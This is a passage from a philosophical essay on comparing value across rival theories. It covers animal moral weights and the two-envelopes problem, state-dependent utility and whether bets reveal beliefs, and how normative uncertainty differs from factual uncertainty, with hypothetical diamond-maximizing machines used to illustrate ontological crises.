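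Karnofsky found method A more intuitive, but it troubled him that he had no clear principle for preferring it. He suggested that the views might be "philosophically incommensurable", meaning that they use different units of value with no way to convert between them. Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to divide its money into separate pools, each managed according to a different outlook. Like Tomasik's parliament, this avoids the need for an exchange rate, but somebody still has to decide the size of each pool.

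### Human experience as the unit

Michael St. Jules, who writes about animal welfare, once agreed with Tomasik but had changed his mind by the start of 2024. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024), he argues that there is a principled reason to prefer method A, because people value their own experiences directly, before they have any theory of what those experiences are. If you burn your hand and later learn that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, or learn which brain system produces pain, you don't change your mind about how bad the burn was.

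Theories of consciousness try to explain these familiar experiences, so St. Jules holds the value of the experiences constant across theories. The remaining uncertainty is about whether chickens have similar experiences and how intense those are. He regards this as an ordinary factual question, like one about the nature of gravity or how common cancer is.

In his analogy, someone values water but doesn't know that ice is made of it. When they find out, they learn that the world contains much more of what they value, but each litre of liquid water is worth the same to them as before. Likewise, discovering that chickens suffer would raise our estimate of how much suffering the world contains without changing how bad human suffering is.

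This resembles the externalist account of "water" on Earth and Twin Earth, with a feeling in place of the sample in the glass. St. Jules quotes an example from Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on which beings matter morally. Muehlhauser imagines spraining an ankle, feeling a rush of pain, and hoping that nothing like "whatever this is" happens to fish. He can pick out the thing he cares about by feeling it, even if every current theory of it is wrong.

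The feeling also supplies a unit, as thirst did for the chemist who had to compare H₂O with XYZ.

St. Jules argues that nobody can use chicken pain as the unit of value, because people understand it only by comparison with their own pain. There is also some chance that chickens feel nothing. In that case, calculating a human's value relative to a chicken's would mean dividing by zero, which makes the expected value of that ratio infinite or undefined. The heat agent would have the same problem if it used motion-heat as its unit while giving some credence to the fluid-only account.

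For the two elephants, the answer depends on why neurons matter. If they are evidence of how intensely an animal feels, you can fix the human's value at 1 in both columns and spare the elephants, whose expected value is 1.25. But if you know what each animal feels and think that a bigger brain makes the same feeling matter more, you can't use human experience to set the exchange rate between the two views.

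### Two fixed points

Derek Shiller used a similar argument to defend the Moral Weights Project, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated how much welfare different farmed animals are capable of. The researchers combined several kinds of evidence, such as brain size and reactions to injury, with different theories of how each relates to pleasure and pain. They gave a human the value 1 in every theory.

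Shiller distinguishes three difficulties that the elephant case combines. One is the pinning problem, in which a name for an unknown quantity, such as "the amount in my envelope", refers to different amounts in different possibilities. He argues that the researchers avoid this problem because people know from introspection how bad a pricked finger feels, whichever theory is right.

The ratio incorporation problem arises when you learn how two values compare but not which of them to revise. Suppose you learn for certain that a donation to charity T does either ten times as much good as one to charity D or half as much, and you consider these equally likely. If you were already confident that a donation to T is worth 10, one to D is worth 1 or 20, which averages 10.5, so D is slightly better. If you were instead confident that a donation to D is worth 1, one to T is worth 10 or 0.5, which averages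 5.25, so T is much better. The ratios and their probabilities are the same in both cases. For animals, Shiller's solution is to always hold the human value fixed and revise the animal's.

The metric locality problem is that there may be no way to convert between two scales, as with Carr's inches and degrees. It makes a little more sense to ask whether Nigel Richards is better at Scrabble than Magnus Carlsen is at chess, but it isn't obvious that there is an answer.

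Shiller argues that two shared points are enough to solve this last problem, as they were for thermometers. If two scales differ only in their zero and unit, a value x on one corresponds to ax + b on the other. Each shared point gives one equation, and two equations determine a and b. For welfare, the first point is 0, the value of not existing as a being with welfare. The second is 1, the welfare that a human is capable of. If both points mean the same in every theory, the distance between them is a common unit, and values such as 0.3 and 1.7 also mean the same in every theory.

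The method assumes that the scales do not stretch or compress the values in between, an assumption Shiller acknowledges is substantial. It also assumes that people can reliably judge their own capacity for suffering. It works most easily if everyone accepts the same theory of value. The project assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, and treated brain size and behaviour mostly as evidence of those experiences.

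According to a post announcing *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a book based on the project and edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer, the results estimate how intense an animal's feelings can be, relative to a human's, assuming hedonism. It says they count as moral weights only on further, controversial assumptions. The main finding is that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than those of humans. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far to compare welfare across species, but argues that many readers have too much confidence in its numbers. One could share these doubts and still accept that the estimates have a common unit.

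### When hedonism is in doubt

Shiller thinks that some theories of value can share a unit too. Suppose one theory values only pleasure and the absence of pain, and another values these for exactly the same reasons but also values personal autonomy. We can then reasonably treat a given pain as equally bad on both theories, and measure the value of autonomy by how much pain would be worth accepting for it on the second theory.

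An example in *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* shows how much depends on the theories' reasons. Its author doubts that the value of helping humans stays fixed when hedonism is in question. As a hedonist, the author would see little reason to save the lives of people whose balance of pleasure and suffering is unknown. The author's real motive is that those people want to live. So in a toy calculation, programmes for human health are worth 1 if hedonism is true and 1,000 if it is false, while programmes for animals are worth 500 and 1. In a comment under his own post, Shiller gives a different version, in which the alternative to hedonism values human flourishing in addition to everything the hedonist values. The animals' relief from pain then keeps its value of 500:

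| | Animal welfare | Human health |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism is true | 500 | 1 |
| Hedonism is false (*Multiplier arguments*) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Hedonism is false (Shiller) | 500 | 1,000 |

With a credence of one half in hedonism, human health comes out ahead in the first version, by 500.5 to 250.5. In the second version the two causes are almost equal, at 500.5 and 500. The difference comes entirely from whether the rival theory gives animal pain the same value as hedonism does.

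This way of setting the unit gives more influence to theories that include more kinds of value. Shiller accepted that a theory on which virtue matters 10,000 times as much as pleasure would carry more weight in the average. He thinks that people who dislike this result should question maximizing expected value rather than the unit. His answer is fair to someone who has good reason to think the theories share a unit. But it makes mistakes about the unit more serious, because a theory that assigns very large values can determine the choice even at a low credence.

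### The alien's calculation

Several readers objected that fixing the human value is arbitrary. One, commenting as titotal, imagines an accident in space where you can save either your human friend or an alien. To make the case as factual as possible, suppose that moral worth is proportional to the number of neurons. Humans have N. You think there is a 50% chance that aliens also have N, a 25% chance that they have N/10 and a 25% chance that they have 10N. The alien's expected number is then 0.5N + 0.025N + 2.5N = 3.025N, so you should save the alien. The alien's companion reasons the same way and tries to save the human. titotal concludes from this symmetry that both are wrong.

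Shiller replies that the two have different evidence, because each knows only its own kind of experience. St. Jules adds that they may also have slightly different concepts of suffering, and so value slightly different things. People with different evidence or different values can reasonably disagree.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Shiller's post, illustrates the objection with a person who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. At first this person has no reason to favour humans or aliens, and would agree to help humans in return for a penny. Then the memories return. However strong the remembered experiences turn out to be, the person uses them as the unit of value, calculates that aliens are worth more on average, and pays two pennies to help aliens. The person was certain to lose a penny overall, and could have known this in advance.

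Shiller answers that such a person needs prior credences about how intense human and alien experience might be. Suppose each has an intensity of either N/2 or N, and one is twice as intense as the other. Someone who discovers that human experience has intensity N then knows that alien experience has intensity N/2. They can't still think alien experience is equally likely to be half or twice as intense, so they shouldn't always switch.

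This answer also explains the error in titotal's symmetrical calculation. If you had the same prior credences about how many neurons each species has, with a finite average, your expected gain from switching would average zero over all the numbers your own species might have. It therefore could not be positive for every number. A human who learned that humans have an unusually large number should expect aliens to have fewer. The human unit is therefore legitimate, but only if the probabilities attached to it already reflect what human experience has turned out to be like.

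That is easier to do for neurons than for feelings. Finnveden agreed that a prior would solve the problem but had never seen anyone supply one. He doubted that the intensity of experience, compared across species, has units that anyone could have prior beliefs about. St. Jules also doubts that people ignorant of all experience could agree on a single scale. He says that humans and aliens could either accept their disagreement and trade, or each give some weight to the other's point of view without averaging the two.

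A commenter on St. Jules's post raises a related doubt by imagining a robot that feels nothing. The robot could learn from interviews that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe. But if God told it that the stubbed toe was one unit of badness, or a thousandth of a unit, neither would surprise it. The commenter thinks theories of welfare are in the same position, so feeling a stubbed toe can't show that two theories imply the same amount of human welfare. If welfare is proportional to the square of the number of neurons on one theory and to the number itself on the other, humans might have far more welfare on the first.

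St. Jules replies that people differ from the robot because they already have the experiences that both theories try to explain. His reply seems right about theories of what produces a given pain, since the commenter seems to have no standard for calling the same stubbed toe worse on one theory than on the other.

### Several kinds of human welfare

"Human welfare" may itself be more than one thing. St. Jules considers an unpleasant feeling and a frustrated preference, such as a considered wish that things had gone differently. He may think it equally likely that the feeling matters twice as much as the preference or half as much. Whichever he uses as the unit, the other is worth 1.25 units on average, so the elephant puzzle also arises within a single person. He has the same difficulty with pains of different intensities, and doubts that there is a precise fact about how bad one of his own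 pains was relative to another.

He therefore repeats the calculation with each possible human reference point as the unit. If the answers differ, he falls back on a method such as the parliament. He also gives a condition under which they would not differ much. Suppose that for every amount x, the probability that a chicken's weight is at least x/100 is at least half the probability that a human's weight is at least x. Then the chicken's expected weight is at least 0.5 × 1/100 = 0.005 of the human's. If the condition holds for each reference point, so does this lower limit, and nobody has to decide how the reference points compare.

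St. Jules thinks that most major moral theories come close enough to meeting the condition. For example, he thinks there is at least a 5% chance that a chicken with a broken bone suffers about as intensely as a human with a similar injury. But the condition fails if humans matter enormously for a reason that doesn't apply to chickens, as many defenders of the human-centric view believe.

### Theories that value different things

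The human-centric view that Karnofsky takes seriously rests on distrust of explicit estimates, or on ideas such as a special obligation to other humans. It doesn't rest on confidence that animals feel nothing, which he thinks the evidence can't justify. Someone can know how bad a burn feels without knowing how strong a special obligation is. So St. Jules's argument doesn't settle the dispute Karnofsky began with, although it does settle the unit of value for someone whose only doubt is what chickens feel.

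Some cases fall in between. Immanuel Kant held that people have direct duties only to rational beings, while later philosophers, including Tom Regan and Christine Korsgaard, extended such duties to animals. St. Jules leaves open whether these philosophers recognise the same reasons as Kant and disagree only about who falls under them, or have introduced reasons of a new kind. One unit could serve for both positions only in the first case.

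The hardest case for him concerns consciousness. Realists believe that experiences have the private, felt qualities they seem to have. Illusionists accept that people are conscious but think introspection misrepresents what happens in the brain, so that nothing has those qualities. The philosopher François Kammerer argues that if such qualities would make pain bad, it would be an amazing coincidence for pain to be exactly as bad without them.

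St. Jules suggests valuing "consciousness, whatever it is". Realists and illusionists agree that something makes people judge that their experiences have special qualities, and one could give that cause the same value under both theories. But he is less convinced by this than by his main argument. A realist who values the qualities themselves would say that the illusionist has left out what matters by keeping only the judgements.

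The heat agent's two accounts of value are related in the same way. An agent that values warmth, whatever it consists of, can use a warm house as a common unit for both accounts, but an agent that values only the fluid can't.

### If there is no fact about how much an animal can suffer

The case for a human unit also depends on there being a fact about how a chicken's suffering compares with a human's. Shiller writes that Tomasik and the researcher Carl Shulman suggested there may be no such fact. On their view, the word "suffering" already contains a judgement of value, so someone who knew everything about an insect's nervous system would still have to decide which of its states to count, and by how much.

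Shiller finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens. He is reasonably confident that insects lack the robust kind of mental state that underlies human consciousness, so the question is how to classify something different. He also notes that an indeterminate welfare range for an animal could represent the lack of a fact, although the project aimed for precise numbers.

St. Jules meets the same problem when he asks how many minds a brain contains. He is fairly confident that his whole brain is conscious, and that his brain minus one neuron would be conscious too, but he doesn't think these are two minds whose interests add up. If they were, the number of minds could grow so fast with the number of neurons that a single whale might outweigh all living humans, which he calls absurd. He regards how to count minds as a moral question. As with the branches of the universe, people could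 agree about the whole physical system and still not know how many times to count it.

If an elephant's welfare is indeterminate, the two views in Tomasik's example are sharpenings, and the person at the buttons has no credences to average them with. Sparing two elephants is worth 2 on one sharpening and 1/2 on the other, compared with 1 for sparing the human, so neither button is determinately better. Sparing five elephants would be worth 5 or 1.25, which is determinately better than sparing the human. Multiplying either column by 1,000 would make no difference.

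## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart

Tomasik's answer to the elephant puzzle depends on whether the doubt is about the animals' brains or about what to value. If these were only two descriptions of the same doubt, choosing one over the other should not change the answer. We can easily restate a doubt about value as a doubt about fact, so anyone who thinks the difference is real has to explain what the restatement leaves out.

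### Utilities that vary between worlds

Suppose an agent values a slice of cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy and at €10 if he didn't. The agent has a single utility function, which takes different values in different possible worlds. It may seem unsure how much cake is worth, but its uncertainty is about whether Oswald shot Kennedy. If its credence that he did is 0.9, a slice has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = €8.20, so the agent should not pay €9 for one.

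It also has a reason to study history. If it could learn the truth before deciding, it would have a 10% chance of finding that the slice is worth €10, buying it and gaining €1. Learning the truth is therefore worth 10 cents to it.

Adding the agent's preferences to its ontology as an extra dimension extends the same method to any doubt about value. Each state then specifies both what the world is like and which utility function is correct. For example, someone who doesn't know whether they would like turning into a whale can consider two possibilities: turning into a whale and liking it, and turning into a whale and not liking it. They can then calculate expected utility as usual.

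A proponent of this method thought it was a fully general solution to uncertainty about preferences, but conceded that setting the relative weights of the utility functions takes some moral philosophy. Assigning probabilities to the weights doesn't help, because the elephant puzzle then arises for the weights. The extra dimension makes the agent's uncertainty look factual, but the agent still needs to get a unit for comparing the utility functions from somewhere else.

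### Exchanging credence for scale

The choice of unit also affects what an observer can learn about the agent's beliefs. Consider an agent with credences p₀ and p₁ in two ontologies and utility functions U₀ and U₁. Another agent's values for O₁ are k times as large, but its odds on O₁ are k times smaller. To make its credences add up to 1, we divide p₀ and p₁/k by their sum, N = p₀ + p₁/k. The other agent's expected utility for an act is then

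(p₀/N) × U₀(act) + (p₁/(kN)) × k × U₁(act) = (p₀ × U₀(act) + p₁ × U₁(act)) / N

The k cancels, and dividing every act's score by the same positive number doesn't change how the acts rank. The two agents therefore make the same choices, as long as nothing they do affects which ontology is right. The heat example showed this for one pair of acts, but the derivation applies to all acts and any number of ontologies, each with its own k.

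Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. It threatens a common method of measuring beliefs, which infers people's credences from the bets they accept. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the method an axiomatic basis in 1954.

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage about a Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through several versions. Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to offer him bets. In one version he thinks success and failure are equally likely, but he would enjoy each dollar half as much if she died, so he is indifferent between a bet that pays $50 if the operation succeeds and one that pays $100 if it fails. An observer who assumes that a dollar is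 worth the same to him either way will conclude that he thinks success is twice as likely as failure.

A husband who thinks success is twice as likely, and whose enjoyment of money would not change, would accept the same bets.

We couldn't tell the two husbands apart by watching them learn, either. Suppose a test gives a result that is twice as likely if the operation is going to fail. Mr Smith's credence in failure rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the confident husband's rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Both are now indifferent between winning $100 on success and $100 on failure. By Bayes's theorem, the result doubles both men's odds on failure, so Mr Smith's odds are still twice the confident husband's, and his halved enjoyment still cancels the difference.

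### Which prize keeps its value

An observer can avoid the problem by assuming that a particular prize adds the same utility in every state. But the inferred credences depend on which prize the observer chooses. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, illustrates this with an example based on a 1990 paper by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Suppose that an event E determines the exchange rate between dollars and crowns. A dollar buys one crown if E happens and half a crown if it doesn't. An agent is indifferent between winning $100 if E happens and winning $100 if it doesn't.

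The agent's bets are consistent with two different credences in E. If dollars keep their value whether or not E occurs, the agent's credence is 1/2. But the same prizes are worth 100 crowns if E occurs and 50 crowns if it doesn't. If crowns keep their value instead, the agent must think E is half as likely as its absence, a credence of 1/3.

Savage's axioms don't settle which assumption is right. They guarantee that a utility function that is the same in every state can represent the agent's choices, but infinitely many other representations fit those choices equally well. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, describes using the same utility function in every state as a convention with no consequences for choice. According to Baccelli, we can safely conclude only that an agent gives positive credence to any event that affects its preferences between acts.

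The earlier test of the chemist's preferences over gambles had the same limitation. We could infer her exchange rate from her indifference between a litre of water on one theory and a litre on the other only because we already knew that her credences were equal. Her choices alone would be equally consistent with her thinking H₂O ten times as likely as XYZ and valuing a litre of XYZ ten times as much as a litre of H₂O.

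Savage replied to Aumann by redescribing Mr Smith's prizes, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" are different prizes. Baccelli objects that Savage's method also requires preferences about acts that give the same prize in every state. Mr Smith would have to have a preference about an act that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. For rival ontologies, the corresponding prize would be something like a unit of fluid-heat in a world where heat is motion. It is hard to see what an agent could base a preference about such a prize on.

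### Disbelief and indifference

In the extreme case, an agent doesn't care at all what happens in some of the worlds it considers possible. Baccelli gives the example of a political expert who is sure a candidate will win an election. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her afterwards. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and someone who judged her opinion by her bets would conclude she expects him to lose.

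Artificial agents can have the same ambiguity. Suppose the diamond machine can consider only universes made of classical atoms, which have no parts. When it observes nuclei and quantum effects, it can't adopt quantum theory. The simplest hypothesis it can adopt may be that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the machine's camera. The machine will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation.

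Another machine might accept quantum physics with near certainty but value only diamonds made of atoms without parts. To this machine, every outcome in a quantum universe has the same value, v. If its credence in being inside the simulation is ε, and V(act) is the expected value of an act if it is, then the act's expected utility is

ε × V(act) + (1 − ε) × v

The last term is the same for every act, so the machine chooses the act with the highest V, however small ε is. It behaves exactly like the machine that can't represent a quantum universe. Both will ignore real carbon and choose acts for their effects in a universe that almost certainly doesn't exist.

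The difference still matters for repairing the machine. Adding quantum theory to its hypotheses won't help if its utility function is still defined only over atoms without parts. The machine would no longer rule out quantum universes, but it would be indifferent to what happens in them, so its designers would see no change in its behaviour.

### Asking an agent instead of watching it

The difference also matters in practice to Mr Smith's wife. If she trusts his judgement, she needs to know whether he thinks her chance of survival is one half or two thirds, not how much he would enjoy his winnings. The two husbands make identical bets, but their opinions about the operation can't both be accurate. If surgeons have performed it many times, hospital records could show whose opinion is closer to the truth, though no records could show how much Mr Smith ought to enjoy a dollar.

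One way to find out Mr Smith's opinion is to ask him about hypothetical choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposes axioms for deriving an agent's credences and utilities together, provided that its actual preferences fit the preferences it would have under a stated probability distribution. For example, the decision theorist could ask Mr Smith to suppose that the operation has an even chance of success. If he is still indifferent between $50 on success and $100 on failure, a dollar must be worth half as much to him after a failure. Since he is also indifferent between these bets without the supposition, his actual credence in success must be one half too. Under the same supposition, the confident husband would prefer the $100.

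*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), a later paper in the same tradition, similarly combines preferences about acts with preferences about lotteries, whose prizes are combinations such as "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli shows that a method of this kind can separate disbelief from indifference. For instance, it could reveal that a diamond machine doesn't care about quantum universes. But it couldn't reveal how likely the machine thinks they are, because none of the machine's preferences depend on that.

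He also points out that some of these preferences don't correspond to any possible choice. Choosing a lottery with a 90% chance of success over one with a 20% chance would mean choosing the beliefs that go with it too, but people always choose with the beliefs they already have. Mr Smith can therefore only tell the decision theorist about such a preference, because no bet would reveal it.

The economist Jacques Drèze developed another method, for agents who can influence which state occurs. If Mr Smith could pay for a better anaesthetist, the amount he was willing to pay would provide information that his bets don't. Some economists believe that choices can reveal beliefs only when agents have such influence. The method can't help with most ontological uncertainty, because nobody can influence whether heat is a fluid or motion.

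Baccelli argues that influence isn't necessary, and that the problem is largely specific to agents that maximize expected utility. For example, an agent's credence that heat is motion might be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and the agent might judge each act by its lowest expected utility in that range. If an act is better on the motion theory than on the fluid theory, its lowest expected utility comes from a credence of 0.2, and a unit of utility on the motion theory counts for 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of a unit on the fluid theory. If the act is worse on the motion theory, its lowest expected utility comes from a credence of 0.4, and the unit counts for 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The rate at which the agent trades utility on one theory for utility on the other therefore changes at the point where an act is equally good on both. An observer who knew the agent's rule could use that point to work out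 how the agent's utility scales for the two theories match up.

An agent with a single credence has the same rate of exchange everywhere, so its choices don't contain the variation in that rate that would help separate credence from scale. The fact that they can't be separated follows from expected utility theory, and is no reason to think that belief and value are the same thing.

### What observation could settle

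The exchange between credence and scale concerns the size of the agent's numbers. Someone might accept that result and still hold that factual and normative doubts differ, because observation can settle factual doubts but only reflection can settle normative ones. In the cake example, the redescription is plausible because the agent can look for evidence about Oswald, so its doubt affects its behaviour as factual doubts usually do.

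Now suppose a fair quantum coin determines the diamond machine's goal. If the coin landed heads, only carbon-12 counts, and if it landed tails, all carbon counts. But an explosion destroyed the sealed box containing the coin before anyone could look. Unlike the contents of the letter in Bostrom's sealed envelope, the result is something no one can ever learn.

The machine should give a credence of one half to each possibility, that carbon-14 counts as carbon and that it doesn't, and maximize the average. It will therefore treat every carbon-14 atom as half a carbon atom. It has no reason to investigate and will never change its mind. It will behave the same as a machine that is certain carbon-14 is worth half as much as carbon-12. If nothing the machine could observe bears on its uncertainty, the uncertainty amounts to a fixed mixture of goals.

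This is a problem for the proposal to treat preferences as another dimension of the ontology. Suppose one adds a dimension for whether carbon-14 deserves to count. If no observation bears on that, the machine will act on the same mixture forever, as with the destroyed coin. People who wonder whether chimpanzees matter as persons, by contrast, consider arguments, imagine cases and sometimes change their minds without learning anything new about chimpanzees.

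A defender of the redescription can reply that arguments are also evidence about what a person would value after thinking for longer. Reflection would then be another way to collect information.

In *Types of uncertainty*, Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler (2013) consider the similar view that doubts about value are doubts about one's own tastes. They find it plausible for someone choosing a car, who may have a settled preference between speed and safety and need only a few test drives to discover it. But a person torn between helping a friend and pursuing their own interests usually wants to know what they should prefer, and learning what they do prefer wouldn't tell them that. In other cases the preference doesn't exist yet. Someone choosing between the violin and fencing will come to appreciate the skills of whichever they take up.

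### The cost of redescription

Bradley and Drechsler argue that redescription makes the remaining uncertainty more severe, not that it is impossible. They call uncertainty mild if an agent has enough information to make a precise judgement, such as a single probability, severe if the agent can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and ignorance if the agent has no relevant information.

Someone may know every specification of a Porsche and a Ferrari and still be unsure how much speed matters compared with comfort. One can call this factual uncertainty by supposing that there are facts about value that the buyer doesn't know. But the buyer then needs probabilities for claims such as "speed matters twice as much as comfort", which are much harder to assess than claims about engines. Bradley and Drechsler compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it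 makes a bigger mound. They think people are normally severely uncertain about such claims about value.

The same thing happens with doubts about the consequences of an act. A person may be unsure whether an umbrella will keep them dry in the rain. They can move this doubt into the description of the world by listing every relevant condition, such as the wind and the holes in the umbrella, but they will rarely know how likely each combination is. Or they can describe the consequence of taking the umbrella more vaguely, as being able to open it when it rains. They can be sure of that consequence, but must then decide how good it is without knowing whether they will still get soaked.

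Their last case is especially relevant to ontologies. An agent may suspect that the truth is something it has never thought of. It can complete its list of states by adding one for "any other possibility", but it has no basis for giving that state a probability and no idea what its acts would lead to there. A physicist in 1780 who allowed for some third theory of heat would have been in this position, unable to estimate what either act in the heat example would yield under a theory nobody had stated.

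This argument shows that redescription has a drawback, but someone could accept it. An agent could represent severe uncertainty about value with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and call all its uncertainty factual. It would then need a decision rule for imprecise credences. Bradley and Drechsler suggest using a set of utility functions instead, which resembles the treatment of indeterminate goals. Either way, the agent has to give up the single expected utility calculation that made redescription attractive.

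### Whether to find out

Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *The Value of Normative Information* (2021) identifies a more formal difference. It seems reasonable to want free information before making a decision. Russell shows that an agent can't always follow this principle for both facts and norms if it gives some credence to the view that risk aversion is rational.

His agents are unsure which of two decision theories is correct, ordinary expected utility theory or a risk-averse theory that gives an improvement with probability p a weight of only p². An even chance of 96 units of utility or nothing is worth 48 under expected utility theory, but 0.25 × 96 = 24 under the risk-averse theory.

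Rita can take this gamble or keep a certain 32 units. She thinks the two theories are equally likely to be right, and an oracle offers to tell her which one is. If she asks, she will gamble if expected utility theory is right and refuse if it isn't. Both theories advise her not to ask:

| | Expected utility theory | Risk-averse theory |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 |
| Refuse | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle first | 40 | 22 |

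On both theories, asking is worse than gambling, because what Rita would do if one theory were right counts as bad on the other. Russell's remedy, like Podgorski's solution for Heloise's presents, is to evaluate an act by each theory only on the supposition that the theory is true. Asking the oracle is then worth 48 on one theory and 32 on the other, an average of 40, compared with 36 for gambling and 32 for refusing, so Rita should ask.

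The remedy creates a problem with ordinary facts. Rico, who is unsure about the same two theories, can either take 23 units for certain or accept a gamble that depends on two fair coins and on which theory is right:

| | Expected utility theory is right | Risk-averse theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 23 | 96 |
| Heads, then tails | 23 | 0 |
| Tails, then heads or tails | 23 | 32 |

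If expected utility theory is right, the gamble is exactly as good as the certain 23. If the risk-averse theory is right, the gamble has a 3/4 chance of at least 32 and a 1/4 chance of 64 more, so it is worth (9/16) × 32 + (1/16) × 64 = 22. Refusing is no worse under the first theory and better under the second, so Rico should refuse.

But suppose Rico can see how the first coin lands before he decides. After heads, the gamble is an even chance of 96 or nothing, which is worth 24 if the risk-averse theory is right. After tails, it is worth 32 on that theory. Both are more than 23, and expected utility theory still ranks gambling and declining equally, so he will gamble however the coin lands. Looking therefore has the same result as accepting the gamble at the start, which he should not do. He should refuse to look, even though looking does not reduce any of the payoffs.

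As long as each theory has enough influence to break a tie, the argument doesn't depend on how likely Rico thinks each theory is, or on a common scale for the two. Russell concludes that uncertainty about normative principles has a different structure from uncertainty about facts, although he is not sure which principle to give up. One could deny that people should always want to know the truth about norms, or accept that it is sometimes rational to avoid learning a fact.

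Russell's result applies to doubts about how to choose under risk. He notes that it leaves open whether information about facts and information about the value of outcomes could both always be worth having. The heat agent's doubt about motion-heat is about the value of outcomes. If all the accounts the agent considers evaluate gambles by their expected value, it can welcome both an experiment on friction and an argument about what is worth wanting. The result therefore refutes the general claim that normative uncertainty is just factual uncertainty under another description, but does not refute that claim for the doubts an ontological crisis most often raises.

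### One model instead of several

De Blanc proposes dropping the distinction between uncertainty about models and uncertainty within a model. The agent in his example, which doesn't know whether its corridor has four places or five, could do this by using one model with nine states, four for the shorter corridor and five for the longer. Its uncertainty about the corridor's length would then be uncertainty about which of the nine states it is in, and it could resolve that by walking to the end and counting its steps.

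The designers have given utilities to only four of the nine states, and the agent has to extend them to the other five. The structure of the corridors suggests that the right end of the longer one should be the best of its five places, but doesn't show that it should have a utility of 1. If the agent gives that end a utility of 2 and the other four places 0, it will accept a greater loss in the shorter corridor to reach it than if it had given it a utility of 1. An observer could explain this equally well by supposing that the agent gave that end a utility of 1 and put twice the odds on the longer corridor. Counting the places would show whether those odds were reasonable, but not whether the utility should have been 1 or 2.
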